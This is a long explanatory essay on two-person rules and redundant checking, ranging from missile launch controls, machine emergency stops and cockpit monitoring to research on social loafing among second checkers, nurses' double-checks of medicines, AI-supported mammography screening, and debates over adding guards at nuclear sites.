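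Letting several crews override one makes sense if a lone objecting crew is more likely than the others to be mistaken, disloyal or cut off from orders. It would be harmful if only the lone crew had noticed that the order was false. Agreement no longer matters after ignition because nobody can recall a launched missile, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Deep underground, missileers watch over America's nuclear weapons* notes.

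Changing a missile's targets also takes two centres. Adkins describes how a second centre continually checks the data that the first transmits, and any mismatch aborts the change. Crews don't need to vote to stop it, which is reasonable because a wrongly aborted change can be repeated.

### What happens if a crew does not answer

A 2020 Air Force Magazine article reported that missile crews must respond to a prompt every six hours, and that after 10 minutes without an answer the missiles begin checking for a launch command from a command aircraft. Because the missiles still need that command, this is not a "dead hand", a system that fires automatically when its operators are dead, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

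The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* corrected that impression. Ground crews normally keep command aircraft from controlling the missiles. If the silos lose contact with the crews, they accept commands from the aircraft by default, but the missiles will not launch unless somebody sends valid codes. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot and historian whom The War Zone quotes, adds that any other control centre can answer the prompt, and that command aircraft are not routinely kept in the air.

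The default exists because an enemy could otherwise disable the missiles by destroying five control centres. Its drawback is that the aircraft's crew would have to act with less information, since they can send commands to launch or inhibit but receive no status reports from the silos.

In peacetime, U.S. Air Force crews may not let the aircraft's "hold-off timer" reach zero unless their emergency procedures authorise it. If no ground centre can stop the aircraft from taking control when it has no authority to do so, somebody has to go to the silo and lock the missile's safety switch by hand.

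The aircraft has its own two-person controls. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022), two locks protect the equipment that holds the codes, and no single person may be able to open both. The crew must also keep the launch control switch off until it has authenticated an order.

The Soviet Perimeter system may have left the decision to launch to people, although many writers have described it as fully automatic. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, says a leader could pass the decision to three duty officers in a deep bunker, who would act if an attack had killed the leadership.

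### What an emergency stop does to a machine

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to its moving parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts or a mechanical brake halts it | Off immediately |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a halt under control | Off after it halts |
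| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a halt under control | Stays on |

Cutting the power at once is the simplest method, and it doesn't rely on the motor or its software working properly. But it may not be the fastest. Suppose that friction alone would take 60 seconds to stop a heavy saw blade after a category 0 stop. If the motor can brake the blade with nine times the force of friction, a category 1 stop would take about six seconds. Cutting the power to a lifting magnet would be worse, because the magnet would drop its load.

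A category 2 stop leaves the power on, which is useful when a robot has to hold something in position between tasks. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. With the power on, a fault could set the robot moving again while someone is beside it.

A companion standard, ISO 13850, sets the rules for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop. The stop must override the machine's other functions, but it must not disable features such as a device for freeing a trapped person. The worker does not have to give a reason for pressing the button.

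The button then stays engaged until somebody deliberately releases it by hand at the same place. Releasing it only permits a restart, and the machine must not move until somebody gives a separate start command. Without this rule, a mechanic who pressed the button before reaching into a jammed machine could lose a hand when a colleague released it. The rule requires two actions to restart the machine, but the same person may perform both.

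American maintenance rules go further. Each worker who services a machine puts a personal padlock on the switch that isolates its power, and normally only that worker may remove it. If six people are working on the machine, it can't restart until all six have taken off their locks. An employer may remove an absent worker's lock, but only after checking that the worker has left the site and trying to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the lock was removed before they start work again.

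### Two pilots with separate sticks

In an Airbus airliner with sidesticks, each pilot has a stick connected to the flight computers. The sticks are not mechanically linked, so moving one does not move the other. If both pilots use their sticks at once, the computers add the two inputs, up to the maximum that one stick could command alone.

Suppose +1 means fully nose-up and −1 means fully nose-down. If one pilot commands +1 and the other −1, the total is zero. If they command +1 and −0.5, the total is +0.5 and the aircraft continues to pitch up, although one pilot is trying to push the nose down. If they command +0.6 and +0.7, the total is limited to +1. Two pilots correcting the same problem can therefore overcorrect.

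Lights and a spoken "dual input" warning alert the pilots when both sticks are in use. Either pilot can take sole control by holding down the red takeover button on their stick, which disables the other stick while they hold it. If both press their buttons, the last to press gets control. On an A320, holding the button for more than 40 seconds keeps the other stick disabled after release, until either pilot presses a takeover button again.

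The takeover button on an Airbus sidestick works at once and needs no consent, so one pilot can take control from another who is confused or has collapsed. But the other pilot can take it straight back. This happened on Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. According to the French accident investigators, the pilot in the left seat announced that he was taking control and took priority, and his colleague almost immediately took it back without saying so.

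Giving the captain permanent priority would prevent this kind of struggle, but the first officer could not take over if the captain endangered the aircraft. Airbus instead relies on the pilots to say clearly who has control.

### A cord that calls for help

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord, or in some plants presses a button. A light and a tune call the team leader, and a board shows which workstation needs help. The line keeps moving until the cars reach a fixed point, usually the end of each workstation. If the leader can solve the problem before then, a second pull cancels the call. Otherwise the line stops at that point.

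If each car spends 60 seconds at a station and a worker pulls the cord after 45, the team leader has 15 seconds to respond before the line stops. Stopping at a fixed point lets the other workers finish what they are doing, so nobody has to leave a bolt half-tightened. The line stops by default, so a team leader can't keep it going by ignoring the call.

According to Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 case study of Toyota's factory in Georgetown, Kentucky, a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and about one of those pulls stopped the line.

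It is practical to give every worker the cord because pulling it calls for help before it stops the line. Suppose that 50 workers each have a 1 per cent chance in any hour of pulling it when no stop is needed. If every pull stopped the line, there would be a needless stop in about 40 per cent of hours. If team leaders cancelled eleven out of twelve of these calls in time, that would fall to about 4 per cent. This arrangement suits a fault such as a badly fitted door, which can travel a few more metres without harm, but a worker caught in the machinery needs an emergency stop.

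### The right to stop work

Many employers in dangerous industries give their workers stop-work authority, the right to halt a job they think unsafe. Under American rules for offshore oil and gas, for example, everyone on a platform, including contractors, must have the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when it creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

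One designated person, who holds what the rules call ultimate work authority, is responsible for restarting work. That person must decide that the danger is over and record the decision in writing, but does not need the agreement of the worker who stopped the job.

Workers without such a scheme have a narrower right to refuse dangerous work. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers had refused to walk on a mesh screen high above a factory floor shortly after a colleague fell through it and died. Their employer sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects workers from discrimination for refusing a task when they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative and lack the time to call an inspector. The regulation does not let them halt other people's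 work.

Norwegian law gives more power to elected safety representatives. A representative who believes that workers' lives or health are in immediate danger may halt the work if nothing else can avert the danger. The work stays halted until the labour inspectorate decides whether it can continue, so the employer can't order a restart on its own. The representative is not liable for the employer's losses, which removes one of the strongest reasons to hesitate.

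There are few good figures on how often people use these rights. In 2011 the RAD Group, an American safety-training firm, published a survey of about 2,600 employees, who said they stepped in on about 39 per cent of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. The firm sells training in how to intervene, so it had an interest in finding a problem, and people may misremember how often they spoke up. The figure also excludes dangers that nobody noticed. Stepping in may mean just a word with a colleague, so formal stops are presumably much rarer.

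Workers may still fear punishment even where the written policy is generous. Shortly before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, its owner, Transocean, commissioned a survey of the crew. The New York Times later reported that only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a potentially risky situation without reprisal. Workers who are afraid to report a danger are unlikely to stop a job over it, especially if every hour of delay is expensive. What happened to the last people who stopped a job, particularly those who turned out to be wrong, would be a better measure than the number of people with the right to stop one.

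### Should one person stop and two restart?

Safety advisers often say that one person should be able to stop something dangerous, but two should have to agree before it restarts. Letting either of two people stop an action has the same effect as requiring both to approve it: fewer dangers are missed, but there are more false stops. Requiring two people to agree to a restart makes the same trade-off. The advice is sound if the system is safe when stopped and a false stop does little harm compared with the harm that stopping might prevent.

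The systems described above follow the first half of the advice more closely than the second.

| System | Who can stop it | What a restart requires |
|---|---|---|
| Factory machine | Anyone who can reach the button | A manual reset and a separate start command, possibly by the same person |
| Machine under maintenance | Each worker with a padlock on the switch | Every worker removes his or her own lock |
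| Toyota assembly line | Any worker, unless the leader cancels the call in time | The problem is under control |
| American offshore work | Anyone on the platform | One designated person decides, and records it in writing |
| Norwegian workplace in immediate danger | A safety representative | A decision by the labour inspectorate |
| Minuteman launch | Any other crew can try, but several crews can override it | An authenticated order and enough launch votes |

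Only the launch requires two people on principle. The others restart once someone has checked a particular condition, such as whether anyone is still inside the machine. One inspector with no stake in the schedule might check properly, while two managers who both want to make up for lost production may approve a restart without checking anything. The number of signatures matters less than whether the people signing have new information and are free to refuse. Padlocks meet both conditions well because a restart needs the consent of the people it could kill.

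The U.S. Air Force also sets conditions for stopping and restarting its launch tests, in which crews send commands to specially prepared missiles while the rest of the squadron stays on duty. If fewer than two control centres can monitor and inhibit the missiles, the test must stop. It may not restart until enough centres are available, even if everyone present is willing to continue.

The first half of the advice fails when stopping is dangerous. Airline pilots normally confirm with each other before shutting down an engine, because they might choose the wrong one. In February 2015, one engine of a TransAsia Airways turboprop lost power shortly after take-off from Taipei, and the captain shut down the other. The aircraft crashed into a river and 43 people died. Taiwanese investigators found that the crew had not followed the procedure for identifying the failed engine before acting. Requiring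 two people to stop the engine would have been better in this case.

In other systems one person should be able to order a stop, but the stop has to do more than cut the power. An hour after the chain reaction ends, a nuclear reactor still produces about 1.5 per cent of its full heat output. For a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is 45 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if the cooling pumps stop too. Some chemical reactions run out of control if the stirrer stops, and it is usually safer to stop a burning train outside a tunnel than inside one.

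Under European machinery law, a machine does not need an emergency stop if the device would neither shorten the stopping time nor help people deal with the danger. For systems like the reactor, engineers have to work out the safe state in advance and give the operator a button that takes the system there.

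## Do second checkers catch what the first person misses?

The calculations for two reviewers assume that each works as hard as a person working alone and judges without copying the other. Researchers have tested these assumptions on control-room operators, nurses, pilots and radiologists. Second checkers usually catch something, but often less than the calculations predict. How much they catch depends largely on what they can see of the first person's work and whether anyone will find out how carefully they checked it.

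### Two people watching one machine

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, looked for it in a simulated chemical plant control room. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ordered chemicals, changed coolant and watched an automated system diagnose the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis, they had to click two buttons to reveal raw data such as temperature and pressure. Half worked alone. The others met a partner, who they believed would watch the same automation, and learned that only the team's result would count.

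The automation made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, and people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. The gap widened during the session. In the teams, at least one partner checked 125 of the diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the 112 for one person.

If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and their checks had fallen at random, together they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. Loafing therefore removed about half of the expected gain. The remaining gain of 13 may be real, since an experiment this small could easily fail to confirm a real gain. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked but not how often they caught errors.

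*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two more experiments, in which the automation did fail. Participants who shared the task and expected only a team evaluation checked less than people working alone and found 25 per cent fewer failures. Even their combined results were no better than those of one person. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already reported that expecting individual feedback reduced the loafing.

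Two people can find more failures than one even if each performs 25 per cent worse than they would alone. If someone working alone finds 80 failures in 100 and each of two partners finds 60, the pair should find 84, provided they miss failures independently. With the same 25 per cent drop, the pair does worse than one person only if that person finds more than about 89 per cent alone. In the 2018 experiments, the solo operators may have been that good, the partners may have tended to miss the same failures, or the gain may have been too small to detect.

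*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and colleagues, 2000) describes an earlier experiment that compared crews with individuals on a simulated flight. It studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, without checking it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same line of research, gives the details. The participants were 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and an automated aid signaled when to press a button.

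The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response, and it gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The experimenters had told everyone that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Participants still missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews and individuals did equally badly on both.

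If the two crew members had watched independently, the crews should have missed an average of only about 0.6 of the six unannounced events. A difference that large between crews and individuals would probably have shown up with 48 of each. But only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments. The result may therefore be better evidence about a busy assistant than about a second person whose only job is to check.

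Neither telling participants that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages significantly reduced their errors. Participants who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They were no better at noticing events the aid had missed, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while catching an omission requires them to keep looking without a prompt.

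The students were competent at the task itself. In a companion experiment with 80 students working alone, those without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of six events, while those with one missed 2.44 of the same six when the aid failed to flag them. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84. An organisation that measured only the overall score would see an improvement and might not notice that its staff had become worse at catching the aid's mistakes.

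Crews of professional pilots also made these errors in a related NASA study. The study had no matching group of solo pilots, so it doesn't show whether a second pilot reduces them.

### When one person checks after another

Many second checks happen in sequence, as when one inspector examines a part and passes it to another. The second inspector may or may not see the first one's findings. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared the two arrangements in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Participants used a mouse to uncover blurred images and searched for a letter E hidden in visual noise, while ignoring the letter F. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E.

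In the blind experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector loafed. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, and teams found 71 per cent. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have found about 64 per cent, so the teams did at least that well. Teams also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per session compared with 1.6, as expected when either person can flag an image.

In the other experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed were their partner's. Cymek had scripted the marks to be perfect for three-quarters of the session and then to stop, as if the partner had grown tired. Second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 9 for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. Yet when the marks stopped, they found nearly as many targets as people working alone (3.05 of nine, compared with 3.21). The two inspectors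 in a team together found about twice as many as one person.

This is encouraging, but Cymek formed the teams afterwards by pairing people's results, so no second inspector saw a real partner's mistakes. The scripted partner also never marked a harmless spot as a target. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep searching after a reliable colleague has started to miss things, but not whether they would overrule a colleague who was confidently wrong.

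Two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey, which Cymek summarises, found more loafing. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. Those who saw the ratings of a nearly perfect partner did substantially fewer checks of their own, while those who could not see their partner's ratings did not cut back. People may be more willing to rely on a colleague when they have other work to do. Even so, teams caught more defects than individuals in both experiments.

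The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students inspect images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Half of them inspected each board after a robot arm had appeared to scan it and mark its defects. The marks, again scripted, were perfect in the first three blocks of 80 images but left out 5 of the 24 defects in the last block.

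People following the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area. The researchers suggest that people who trusted the robot still searched but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a supervisor could not identify a poor check from its duration or from a software log of mouse movements.

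The evidence is thin, since it comes from five defects per person. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Although people were worse at finding what the robot missed, in the last block the pair together found about 22 of the 24 defects, compared with about 19 for people working alone. The robot marked 19 of those defects and its human partner found 3.3 more. A less attentive second checker can still improve the result if the first checker is good.

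### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before giving it, especially to a child. In an independent check, each nurse works out the right patient, drug and dose without knowing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by saying, "This is 5 milligrams of morphine for the boy in bed four." If the right dose is 0.5 milligrams, the second nurse has already heard the wrong number and may look for evidence that it is right instead of calculating the dose afresh.

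Hospital records make it hard to tell whether a second check was independent, because checks that were and checks that weren't both end with two signatures. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks.

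Douglass and colleagues tested double-checking in a randomised simulation. PSNet, an American government patient-safety site, summarises the trial in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018). Forty-three pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers had planted a wrong vial and a mistake in a weight-based dose. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, reports the detection rates in *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*.

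| Planted error | Caught with a single check | Expected from two independent checks | Caught with a double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 79% | 100% |

The third column is calculated as if each nurse in a pair would catch the error as often as a nurse checking alone. The real pairs did better, perhaps because talking a dose through helps people notice a mistake, or perhaps by chance. The percentages correspond to about 22 pairs in one group and 21 in the other, so the wrong-dose result is roughly two pairs compared with seven.

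Even if all 21 pairs catch a wrong vial, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 13 per cent. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. It's easier to notice a wrong label on a vial than an error in a calculation that gives a plausible number, and the second nurse may find the calculation as hard as the first did.

The results were less favourable on real wards. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

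Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a primed check for 92 per cent of these and an independent one for only 1 per cent, or 36 doses. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower when nurses completed the double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. This is weak evidence against primed checks, because only 231 doses without a complete check were available for comparison. It provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few.

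Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did it about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower when they did. A nurse who asks for a check because something looks odd may well get more careful attention than one who asks because the policy requires it. But nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful in general, or may ask when the ward is quiet, so the check itself may not be the reason for the lower odds.

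Westbrook and colleagues report that each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. If both figures applied to the same ward, nurses would spend about 124 hours on double-checks for each error they prevented. That might be worthwhile for a chemotherapy drug that can kill a patient, but not for paracetamol.

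*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and judged only three to be of good quality. It reports that one of the three found a significant reduction in errors, one did not, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. A trade-press reply in PSQH, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, objects that both of the good studies of effectiveness favoured double-checking. One of those two was the trial by Douglass and colleagues, which had a clear result for wrong-vial errors and an uncertain one for wrong-dose errors, so the disagreement is partly about how to count that trial.

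*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) describes a newer trial of checks designed to be independent, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals taking part in 41 two-hour simulations. Independent double-checking improved error detection among experienced nurses but not among nurses early in their careers, and it added about five minutes to each set of medicines. An inexperienced nurse may check a dose independently and still not know that it is wrong.

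A second check can also fail because nobody checks the right thing. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), observers counted 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and missed the mistake. Presumably they did not properly check that step in the other 15. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation with planted hazards, hospital staff completed a median of only one of the seven double-check items. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

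A specific prompt may help. ECRI describes a 2010 simulation in which second nurses used a checklist to look for medicines meant for another patient. They detected 15 per cent of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80 per cent with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. In Skitka's experiment, the single word "Verify", which did not specify what to compare, had no effect.

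### The pilot who watches

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors the flight path and instruments and speaks up if something is wrong. In 1994 the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. It identified 302 errors, and in 31 of the 37 accidents a crew member had failed to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake.

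The board looked only at flights that crashed or came close, so its 84 per cent figure does not measure how often monitoring fails overall. When a monitoring pilot catches a dangerous error, there is usually no accident to review. If monitoring pilots caught 99 per cent of dangerous errors and every remaining error caused an accident, an accident review would still find a monitoring failure in every case.

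The review is more useful for showing when monitoring failed. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. First officers may have found it harder to challenge a captain than the other way round. Captains may also have taken the controls more often when conditions were difficult, which would produce the same pattern even if first officers did not defer to them.

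Key Dismukes and Ben Berman had observers sit in the cockpit on 60 ordinary airline flights. Their *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010) reports 899 departures from procedure, about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 involved monitoring and 194 involved checklists. Many of the monitoring lapses were late or missing callouts, such as failing to announce that the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude.

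The crews caught and corrected fewer than a fifth of the deviations from procedure. Most were minor, and a pilot who knows that a missed callout does not matter today may reasonably let it pass. But the monitoring pilot is supposed to make that callout on every flight because the pilot flying will occasionally have forgotten to level off. Skipping the callout usually does no harm, so pilots get little feedback that would teach them not to skip it.

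Sixty flights can show how often crews omit a check, but they are far too few to show how often an omission leads to a crash. The pilots may also have been more careful than usual because an observer was behind them.

### Two readers of the same X-ray

Breast screening provides much larger numbers. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a discussion or another reader often settles any disagreement. About 3 to 5 women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, so most of the mammograms each reader sees show healthy breasts. According to Cymek, some studies of double reading found a small improvement in detection, some found none, and others found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected.

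The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in Sweden, tested whether software could replace much of the second reader's work. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Because the software's scores also determined which women got a second reader, the trial was not a simple comparison of two readers with one.

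| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-positive rate | 1.4% | 1.5% |

Radiologists carried out 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI-supported group and found 29 per cent more cancers. More detections are not always better, because some of these cancers might never have harmed the woman, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Some are cancers that the readers missed, while others were not yet visible at the screening and grew quickly afterwards.

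The trial's results for interval cancers were published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The AI-supported group had 12 per cent fewer of these cancers, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The upper end was within the 20 per cent increase that the trial allowed for AI support to count as no worse than double reading. The results did not show that AI support was better at preventing interval cancers.

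The two groups were almost the same size. The AI-supported readers found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group they screened had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, and others may never have needed treatment. All of them count as successes in the table's rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent.

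MASAI is good evidence that this combination of software and selective double reading provides nearly all the benefit of having a second radiologist read every examination. It does not show how one unaided radiologist would have done, or what happens when the software is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of wrong advice by giving 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

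These results are compatible because a reader who relies heavily on accurate software can do well on average but badly when it errs, as the students with Skitka's automated aid did. But Dratsch and colleagues made the software err far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and their readers knew that no patient's health depended on the answer.

The MASAI trial was large but recorded only 175 interval cancers, so its estimate is very uncertain. Detecting a difference in rarer errors requires even larger trials. Suppose that a harmful error gets past a single checker once in 10,000 checks and that a second checker would halve this rate. A trial would need about 470,000 checks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

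Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, but people may search differently when errors are common. Searchers tend to miss a higher share of targets when targets are rare, and targets were about 25 times as common in Cymek's images as cancers are in screening. Airport security counters this tendency by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often, which helps them detect real ones, and their employer can measure how many of the fake weapons each screener catches.

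## Why do two people sometimes make the same mistake?

Two careful people can make the same mistake. Both may rely on the same false information, or one may have doubts but say nothing because the other seems sure. Neither problem comes from a lack of effort, so telling people to try harder does little good.

### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to post more guards at its nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. His three reasons all apply to second parties in general.

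An extra component can cause a common-cause failure, which Sagan calls a common-mode error, by failing in a way that disables the others, as when one of an aircraft's engines catches fire. Suppose that an airliner can fly on any one engine. On each flight, every engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fire that destroys the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 1,010 in a million. A second engine cuts it to about 21 in a million, but a third raises it to about 30, because two engines rarely stop on the same flight and the third engine adds another possible source of fire.

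Similarly, an extra guard may be working for the attackers. If each guard had a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, a force of five would include a traitor about 5 per cent of the time, and a force of 20 about 18 per cent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers never to assume that their staff are too loyal to become a threat. It describes a politician whose principal guard killed him in 2011 after seven years with the family.

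A shared cause of failure can also come from outside the system. Downer, who studies redundancy in aviation, describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that began losing power from all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. It had flown into volcanic ash, which affected every engine in the same way.

Sagan's second reason is shirking, another name for social loafing. The third is overcompensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard exists. If a second approver halves the chance that a risky payment is fraudulent, and the bank then makes twice as many risky payments, it loses as much as before. Overcompensation may have contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The maker of the booster rockets recommended launching in unusually cold weather and argued that if the first rubber seal in a joint did not seat, the second would, but the cold had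 stiffened both seals.

### How strong are these effects?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's warning was a reason to design a guard force carefully but did not show that extra guards do more harm than good. Sagan had not claimed that they do. Whether they do depends on how strong the three effects are, and there were no public data on that.

Bunn recalculated Sagan's curve for shirking to show how much it depends on the assumptions. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a team of six is completely ineffective. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, and then tried 0.95. He also considered a large site where a lone guard is 10 per cent effective and each extra guard at first makes everyone a fifth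 more effective. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that they succeed or fail independently.

| Guards | Minus 15 points each (Sagan) | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each | Starts at 10%, then grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
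| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps, which supports two-person rules. The first three columns differ widely only from about the fourth guard onwards. The last column starts much lower because it assumes that a lone guard can do little at a large site. But all four columns treat the guards' remaining failures as independent, and Sagan points out that common causes may link them.

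Bunn also gave reasons why guards might do better in a larger force. Some American guards had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but they might fight if they expected to win. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule on its own critical tasks. If one of five guards facing three attackers is a traitor, the force is in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 should make little difference. But Bunn also pointed out that adding guards in a hurry can mean longer shifts and weaker background checks. Interviews provided some evidence that both were already happening at American plants.

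Bunn suggested collecting data from mock attacks, in which guards and pretend intruders fight with equipment like laser tag gear. These exercises could show how a guard force's size affects its performance, but they would be less useful for measuring shirking, since guards know when they are being tested.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer model of an organisation that hires guards until it feels secure. The results supported two of them. Common-cause failure made security decline, while shirking wasted guards and worsened the decline. Overcompensation alone did not cause this decline, but it left the organisation more exposed to infiltration.

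The equations in an earlier conference version of the paper show why security falls. Without infiltrators, the organisation needs ten guards, and it can properly supervise ten. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that infiltrators average 0.1 per cent of the force if it is 10 per cent too large to supervise, and 1 per cent if it is 20 per cent too large. Each infiltrator adds ten times the attackers' original strength, so an organisation with 11 guards needs about 11, but one with 12 needs 22. If managers respond by hiring more, they fall further behind. The collapse therefore comes from a steep jump in an assumed infiltration rate, which nobody has measured.

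The result for shirking also depends on an assumption. In the model, guards are 70 per cent effective when there are 20 per cent more of them than the site needs, and never less than 55 per cent effective. At a site that needs ten guards, 12 therefore do the work of 8.4, which is less than ten would do, and 20 do the work of 11. An organisation that keeps hiring eventually becomes secure at great expense, but one that adds only two guards becomes less secure. Ghaffarzadegan counts shirking as a source of inefficiency, but over part of the range it causes extra guards to reduce security, as Sagan feared.

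### The wingman's answer

On 14 April 1994, two U.S. Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a zone where Iraqi aircraft were banned. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, describes what the people involved knew and what they could have done.

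The fighter pilots did not know that any friendly helicopters were in the area. They found two slow aircraft on radar and queried them electronically, but got no consistent friendly reply. They twice reported the contacts to an AWACS, a radar aircraft controlling flights in the zone. Its crew knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone but did not tell the pilots. According to a timeline in The Virginian-Pilot, the crew at first answered "clean there", meaning that their radar showed nothing at that spot. The helicopters' signals then appeared on their screen, but nobody told the pilots.

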